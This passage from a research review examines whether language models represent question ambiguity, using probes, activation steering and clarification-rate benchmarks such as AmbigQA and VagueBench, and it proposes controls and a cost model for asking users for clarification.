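With a cosine of 0, a system could use the ambiguity probe to decide when to ask the user and the ignorance probe to decide when to look something up. With a cosine of 0.9, the ambiguity probe would mostly indicate that a direct answer is risky, without showing why. With a cut-off halfway between the average scores for ambiguous and clear questions, it would flag 12% of clear questions that the model could answer but 46% of those it could not. With a cosine of 0.3, it would flag 21% of the clear questions that the model could not answer. That rate would be tolerable in many systems, but not where most users ask about obscure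 facts.

The cosine alone can mislead. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their correctness directions from different specialized datasets were mostly at right angles, although all predicted the same property. Limited data also makes each direction noisy, which lowers the cosine between them. Researchers should therefore train two ambiguity probes on separate halves of the data and measure the cosine between them, then do the same for ignorance. If each pair had a cosine of only 0.5, an observed cosine of 0.3 between ambiguity and ignorance would imply a true value of about 0.6. The transfer scores are a necessary check because, unlike the cosine, they don't depend on hidden states spreading equally in every direction.

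An ambiguity probe trained on known facts might work well on "What's the capital?" but fail on shared names when the model has no information about either person, and the cosine would not show this. Someone who has never heard of either Clay Matthews cannot tell that there are two of them. If the probe's AUROC on shared names fell from 0.90 in the left column to 0.50 in the right, that would be good evidence that it had detected ambiguity through the model's information about the people and not through the wording. The probe would then also miss ambiguity where the model has the least information.

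None of the probing studies discussed here trains on one of these contrasts and tests on the other. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) addresses a closely related question by evaluating uncertainty measures according to the source of the uncertainty. A partial test would be easy because Liu and colleagues and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and read the hidden state at the end of the question or prompt. One could train both probes at the same layer and token, then run the ambiguity probe on clear birth-year questions to see whether it gives higher scores to the ones Qwen gets wrong.

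## Whether the model acts on the signal

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. If a model did use a signal of ambiguity, its replies should depend on that signal. Its reply to "What's the capital?" might be a question about which country the user means, a list of several capitals, or an answer that names the assumed country. Models rarely generate clarifying questions unless someone instructs or trains them to. Researchers have therefore tried to link the signal to the reply, either by altering the model's hidden states or by building a system that requests clarification when a probe's score is high.

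### Recognizing ambiguity and asking about it

Su and Cardie gave ten models the same 1,000 AmbigQA questions in two ways. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, they answered it, and another model, GPT-5-nano, checked the replies for clarifying questions. These are the results for six of the ten:

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
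|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

GPT-4o recognized four in five of the 575 ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only three questions. Every model refused to answer fewer than 2% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing".

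The models' judgments are weak evidence that they can tell which questions are ambiguous. GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it asked them slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie also had the models classify rewrites of the ambiguous questions, which gives the same contrast that Zhang and colleagues used to train their AmbigQA probes. The ten models' accuracy, averaged over original questions and rewrites, was 54% to 62%, compared with 91% to 95% for the probes. The two studies used different models, but the probed models did about as badly when Zhang and colleagues prompted them. Either models cannot report a signal that they have, or much of what the probes detect is something other than ambiguity.

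The true ask rates could be somewhat higher than the measured ones, though probably not high enough to close the gap. Su and Cardie prompted the models to answer directly, which discourages questions. The judge's labels are also inconsistent. They show GPT-4.1 answering 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, refusing none and asking for clarification on 0.3%, so at least 99.2% of the replies must be plain answers, but the judge labeled only 91.7% that way.

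Attaching Wikipedia passages to the questions made the models ask for clarification even less often. The rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3% of ambiguous questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 4.9% to 2.4% for Haiku. GPT-4o also recognized fewer of the ambiguous questions with the passages, 62% instead of 80%. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the passages as a sign that a question is answerable, even when it has several readings.

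Newer models behave in much the same way. Zhang, Bao and colleagues, who built VagueBench, tested seven models on 250 complete requests and two vaguer versions of each. GPT-5.4 asked about 10.8% of the vaguest versions, the highest rate of the seven. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, asked so rarely that vagueness made almost no difference:

| Qwen3.5-27B | Complete request | Task unclear, details kept | Task unclear, details removed |
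|---|---|---|---|
| Without special instructions | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| With a prompt that encourages questions | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| After training to ask | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

Zhang, Bao and colleagues interpret the second row as evidence that the model has a suppressed ability to ask. The prompt made the model ask more often, but it asked about complete requests nearly as often as vague ones, so the prompt did little to make it ask specifically when information was missing.

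Training did link Qwen's questions to the vagueness of the request. The researchers used a stronger model to propose questions at each point in a conversation and a simulated user to answer them. They then trained Qwen to favor questions that uncovered missing details and led to better final answers. Qwen must therefore be able to compute something that separates the study's vague requests from its complete ones. That could be length, since the vaguest versions keep only a short phrase about the topic.

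AmbigQA is a harder test because the trained models had not seen it. After training, Qwen asked for clarification on 16.3% of ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%, and Gemma 3 27B, trained the same way, did so on 34.4%, also up from 1.1%. The reported F1 scores imply that Qwen also asked about roughly 8% of the clear questions and Gemma about 20%. Training on plainly incomplete requests therefore carries over only partly to questions whose ambiguity takes knowledge to notice.

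Few studies include both probing and behavioral tests. *FinInteract* (2026), which covers ambiguous questions about finance, does. Linear probes could detect ambiguity and its type in four open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, while the leading commercial models usually chose the obvious reading without asking for clarification. But the commercial models were not the ones probed, and the two larger open models did sometimes ask. The results therefore don't establish that a single model encodes ambiguity but fails to act on it.

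A model can also act on ambiguity without asking a clarifying question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from requests to three research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing the omissions. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. Su and Cardie's judge would count such a reply as a plain answer, so measuring only how often models ask questions understates how often they respond to ambiguity.

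In three of the four conditions, report quality fell further when agents stated an assumption than when they didn't notice a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed only the more serious gaps, which an assumption is least likely to fill correctly.

### How steering changes the replies

The signal may influence the reply too weakly to produce a clarifying question, so low ask rates do not rule out a connection. Activation steering tests for such an influence by adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs.

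Zhang and colleagues build their steering vector, $\Delta$, from 100 ambiguous questions on which the model abstained (declined to answer or asked for clarification) and 100 clear questions. They add a suffix to each question to reinforce the intended style of response, then average the hidden states over all tokens to get one vector for each question. They subtract the midpoint between the two groups' averages from each vector, and $\Delta$ is the direction in which the 200 resulting vectors vary most.

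The steered hidden state is

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,(m \odot \Delta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $m$ is a list of zeros and ones that selects which coordinates to change. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. For example, let $h$ be (2, 1, 0), $\Delta$ be (0.6, 0, 0.8) and $\alpha$ be 5. Steering every coordinate gives (5, 1, 4), but with $m$ = (1, 0, 0) only the first coordinate changes, which gives (5, 1, 0).

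Zhang and colleagues write the formula with the averaged hidden state, but the model has a separate hidden state for each token, so they presumably added the vector to each one. They don't report the value of $\alpha$.

For each model and dataset, the steering experiment used 500 ambiguous questions that the model had originally answered directly, so the abstention rate began at 0%. Steering changed the AENs alone (the one to three coordinates that dominate the probe), the 50 or 100 coordinates with the largest probe weights, or the full vector. The table gives the resulting abstention rates.

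| Model and dataset | AENs | Top 50 | Top 100 | Full vector | AENs' share of full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, AmbigQA | 18.0% | 27.4% | 38.4% | 68.8% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B, SituatedQA | 23.8% | 32.8% | 35.4% | 73.6% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AmbigQA | 52.0% | 54.6% | 58.2% | 62.8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SituatedQA | 50.4% | 62.6% | 74.0% | 93.2% | 54% |
| Gemma 7B, AmbigQA | 13.2% | 20.0% | 28.8% | 53.6% | 25% |
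| Gemma 7B, SituatedQA | 11.6% | 16.0% | 17.6% | 56.8% | 20% |

Llama is the only model in which the AENs capture most of the full steering effect, although Zhang and colleagues state this as a general conclusion. Mistral and Gemma each have a single AEN that detects ambiguity almost as well as the whole hidden state, but steering it produces at most a third of the full effect. A coordinate can therefore predict the label very well while having only a modest influence on the reply.

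They also divide each increase in abstention by the number of coordinates changed, and find that AENs are at least ten times as efficient as larger sets. This measure strongly favors small sets. Abstention cannot exceed 100%, so steering all 4,096 coordinates of Llama or Mistral can gain at most 0.024 percentage points per coordinate. A single coordinate that raised abstention by one point would score about 40 times that.

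Zhang and colleagues also subtracted the vector from ambiguous questions on which the models had abstained, again changing only the AENs. This turned 53–56% of Llama's abstentions into direct answers, 20–23% of Mistral's and 17–18% of Gemma's.

These reverse effects are about as large as the forward ones. They also depend on whether the vector is added or subtracted, which shows that the AENs do more than disrupt the reply. This needed checking because each test starts with only one kind of reply, so any disturbance might move replies away from it. When Zhang and colleagues added the vector to questions on which the models already abstained, 92.6% to 98.8% of the replies remained abstentions. For Llama on AmbigQA, adding the vector changed 1.2% of abstentions, while subtracting it changed 56.2%.

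Some of the smaller effects may still be noise. The baseline is 0% because the researchers selected questions the model had answered directly, but a second unsteered run might contain some abstentions. Adding the vector should not turn abstentions into other replies, yet it did so in 1.2% to 7.4% of cases, perhaps because of variation between runs or errors by the judge. If noise also turns direct answers into abstentions at a similar rate, it could account for a noticeable part of Gemma's 11.6%, but not of Llama's 50.4%.

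### Ambiguity or abstention

The two groups behind the steering vector differ in more than ambiguity. The model abstained on the ambiguous questions and answered the clear ones, so the contrast also includes the difference between abstaining and answering. With $\mu$ for the average hidden state of each kind of question, the difference between the groups has two parts:

$$\mu_{\text{amb, abstain}} - \mu_{\text{clr, answer}} = (\mu_{\text{amb, abstain}} - \mu_{\text{amb, answer}}) + (\mu_{\text{amb, answer}} - \mu_{\text{clr, answer}})$$

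The first part compares cases where the model abstains on ambiguous questions with cases where it answers them. The second compares ambiguous questions with clear ones when the model answers both. Steering with the first part should change whether the model abstains even if it has no signal of ambiguity, so only the second part tests whether such a signal affects the reply.

Zhang and colleagues could have made this comparison, since they had plenty of ambiguous questions that the models answered directly. If a vector built from those questions and clear ones also made the models ask clarifying questions, that would be good evidence that models use the signal. If it had no effect while the first part did, the original vector would be controlling whether the models abstain.

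The suffixes reinforce a different style of response in each group, and the averages include the suffix tokens, so the vector probably also reflects the difference between the suffixes.

Zhang and colleagues' measure of success also does not separate ambiguity from abstention. They used GPT-4.1 to judge the replies, with instructions to count a reply as abstention if it asks for missing information or refuses because of a lack of information. One example of an acceptable reply to "Who won the NBA finals" is that the model has no real-time information and the user should check the news. That reply explains a limit of the model and doesn't ask which year the user means.

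In the published examples of steered replies, none of the three models asked the user anything. Before steering, Gemma named a prime minister when asked "Who is the current prime minister of iraq?" After steering, it replied that it had no access to real-time information. Llama first named "Baby Shark Dance" as the most-viewed video on YouTube. After steering, it replied that it could not search for a specific video but could describe popular ones up to 2023. Mistral came closest to recognizing ambiguity. When asked who had won the most men's world cups, it replied after steering that the answer depended on context, but it didn't mention that several sports have a world cup.

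A stricter measure would count only replies that identify what is missing. "Which sport do you mean?" shows that the model has distinguished the possible readings, whereas a remark about real-time information would also fit a clear question about today's weather. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate rates for the two kinds of reply.

They also don't report steering the model on unambiguous questions. On TriviaQA, they ran only the AEN classifier. Adding the vector to "What's the capital of France?" would show whether the model invents a missing detail, declines to answer or still replies "Paris".

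### Whether other coordinates would do the same

Showing that AENs have a special causal role requires comparing them with other coordinates, but Zhang and colleagues report no test with randomly chosen ones. The top 50, the top 100 and the full vector all include the AENs, so results from these sets can't show what effect the remaining coordinates have on their own.

A fair comparison must also match the size of the change. The AENs differ most between ambiguous and clear questions, so the steering vector probably has its largest entries there. Suppose the vector has length 1 and its entry for Mistral's AEN is 0.5. The other 4,095 entries then have a typical size of 0.0135, so steering changes the AEN 37 times as much as a typical coordinate. Changing one random coordinate by its own small entry would almost certainly have no effect, but this would not show the AEN is special.

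One could instead steer random coordinates, keeping the signs of their entries in the vector and scaling them up until the total change matches that for the AENs. If this raised Mistral's abstention rate on AmbigQA to about 18%, the AEN would have no special role. If the rate stayed near zero, it would have unusual influence on abstention. Steering with the full vector except its AEN entries would also show how much the model depends on them.

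Mistral needs another control because its AEN matches a known massive activation. A large change to this coordinate might alter attention throughout the model and affect the reply for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. In models with more than one known massive activation, steering the others would help test this.

Transfer between datasets can't replace these controls. Steering Llama's AENs with a vector built on AmbigQA produced 50% abstention on SituatedQA, about the same as with a vector built on SituatedQA itself. For Mistral and Gemma, the masked vector has only one nonzero entry, so vectors from the two datasets can differ only in that entry's sign and size, and transfer requires little more than that the signs match.

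### Steering for unanswerability and for clarification

Research on unanswerable questions shows how hard it is to tell whether a signal represents something about the question or just makes the model abstain. Lavi and colleagues steered models along an unanswerability direction at one layer and one formatting token just before the reply, using a prompt that allowed models to reply that a question was unanswerable. When they added the direction at the highest strength, models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted the same amount, the rates were 19.4% and 2.0%.

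This is convincing evidence that the direction affects abstention, but not that the models use it as information about the passage. A model would abstain on answerable questions if it represented the answer as missing, but also if the direction triggered abstention directly. The second explanation is plausible because Lavi and colleagues selected the direction for its effect on the word "unanswerable".

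After the subtraction, the models still abstained almost ten times as often on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, so some information about the missing answer must reach the reply by another route. An ambiguity signal might also affect the reply through several routes, and steering one direction would not reveal all of them.

Riedler and colleagues set a more demanding target for their vision-language models, counting whether the reply asked for clarification or listed the possible answers. On the 300 ambiguous test questions from ClearVQA, steering alone produced clarification less than 20% of the time in all three models. Qwen3-VL's clarification rates show how much the prompt mattered:

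| Method | Clarification rate |
|---|---|
| Steering only | 3% |
| Prompt only | 44% |
| Prompt and steering | 92% |

Steering added 48 percentage points when the prompt told the model how to handle ambiguity, but almost nothing when it didn't. The direction seems to strengthen a behavior the prompt has already made available. This may also explain why Zhang and colleagues achieved such high rates without such a prompt. They counted general refusals, which chat models often produce anyway, whereas a useful clarifying question requires the model to work out what is missing.

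### Asking when a probe's score is high

A system can also use the signal without changing the model's behavior. Liu and colleagues built one that asks the user for clarification if a probe's score exceeds 0.5 and otherwise lets the model answer. They chose this cut-off from five candidates between 0.1 and 0.9 because it gave the best detection accuracy.

They tested the system on the ambiguous versions of their medical exam questions. The table shows how many percentage points the system added to the models' answer accuracy, with the gains from the self-rating method ASK4CONF in brackets.

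| Model | CV-MedQA | CV-MedMCQA | CV-MedExQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8 (3.1) | 6.1 (0.8) | 8.9 (1.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0 (4.2) | 6.0 (1.6) | 7.6 (1.0) |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 15.6 (7.9) | 17.5 (7.0) | 10.3 (6.0) |
| BioMistral-7B | 4.8 (2.0) | 5.2 (2.6) | 11.9 (6.8) |

Whenever the probe flagged a question in this experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced it with the original exam question, which contained every detail that the rewriting model had removed, rather than asking a user to clarify. A real patient may not know their blood pressure or the results of a physical examination. The gains therefore measure the benefit of complete information and would probably be smaller in real conversations.

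The test also gives a detector no reason to be selective, because it contains only ambiguous questions. Let $A_{\text{amb}}$ be a model's accuracy on the ambiguous versions, $A_{\text{clr}}$ its accuracy on the clear versions and $r$ the share of ambiguous questions that the detector flags. If flagged questions benefit from clarification about as much as the others, the system's accuracy is

$$(1-r)\,A_{\text{amb}} + r\,A_{\text{clr}}$$

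Since clear versions are easier to answer, accuracy is highest when $r$ is 1. A program that flagged every question without reading it would do at least as well as the probe. (A selective detector could do better only if it happened to skip questions that the model answers correctly in their vague form and wrongly in their clear form.)

ASK4CONF may therefore have smaller gains only because it flags fewer questions at the chosen cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute the probe's advantage partly to avoiding unnecessary requests about clear questions, but this test included none. Their detection results are better evidence that the probe could avoid such requests, at least for exam-style questions.

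### Including clear questions and the cost of asking

To find out whether a probe helps, one would test it on a mixture of ambiguous and clear questions and charge for every clarification request. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions that are ambiguous, $f$ the share of clear questions that the detector flags by mistake, $g$ the average gain in accuracy from clarifying an ambiguous question, and $c$ the cost of asking, in the same units. If asking about a clear question has no benefit, the average net gain per question is

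$$B = \pi r(g-c) - (1-\pi)fc$$

A cost of 2 percentage points means that 50 requests are worth making only if they lead to at least one additional correct answer. Suppose clarification adds 10 points of accuracy, close to the average of 9.5 that Liu and colleagues report, and a probe flags 90% of ambiguous questions and 10% of clear ones. These are its net gains in percentage points, compared with those from asking about everything:

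| Test | Probe | Ask about every question |
|---|---|---|
| All questions ambiguous, no cost | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 30% ambiguous, cost of 2 points | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% ambiguous, cost of 5 points | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The first row corresponds to Liu and colleagues' test, where asking for clarification on every question works best. The probe becomes more useful as clear questions become more common and the penalty for asking grows.

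The best cut-off also depends on the penalty for asking. Suppose a question has probability $p$ of being ambiguous, clarifying an ambiguous question gains $g$ points, and asking loses $c$ points. Asking then has an expected benefit of $pg - c$, so the system should ask when $p$ is greater than $c/g$. With a gain of 10 points and a penalty of 2, the cut-off is 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 is best only if the penalty is half the gain. Medical systems might need a lower cut-off because a wrong answer can do serious harm. This rule works only if the probe's scores are reliable probabilities, which they were not on the unfamiliar medical specialties in CV-MedExQA.

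VagueBench already includes two parts of such a test: complete requests, which reveal unnecessary questions, and a simulated user who discloses a missing detail only when the model asks about it. A generic request for more information therefore yields little. Zhang, Bao and colleagues note that their simulated user is unusually cooperative, since real people may give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to explain. Researchers could use a probe in this setting to decide when the model should ask, and compare it with a word-based classifier. If the classifier achieved the same net gain, the system would not need access to the model's hidden states.
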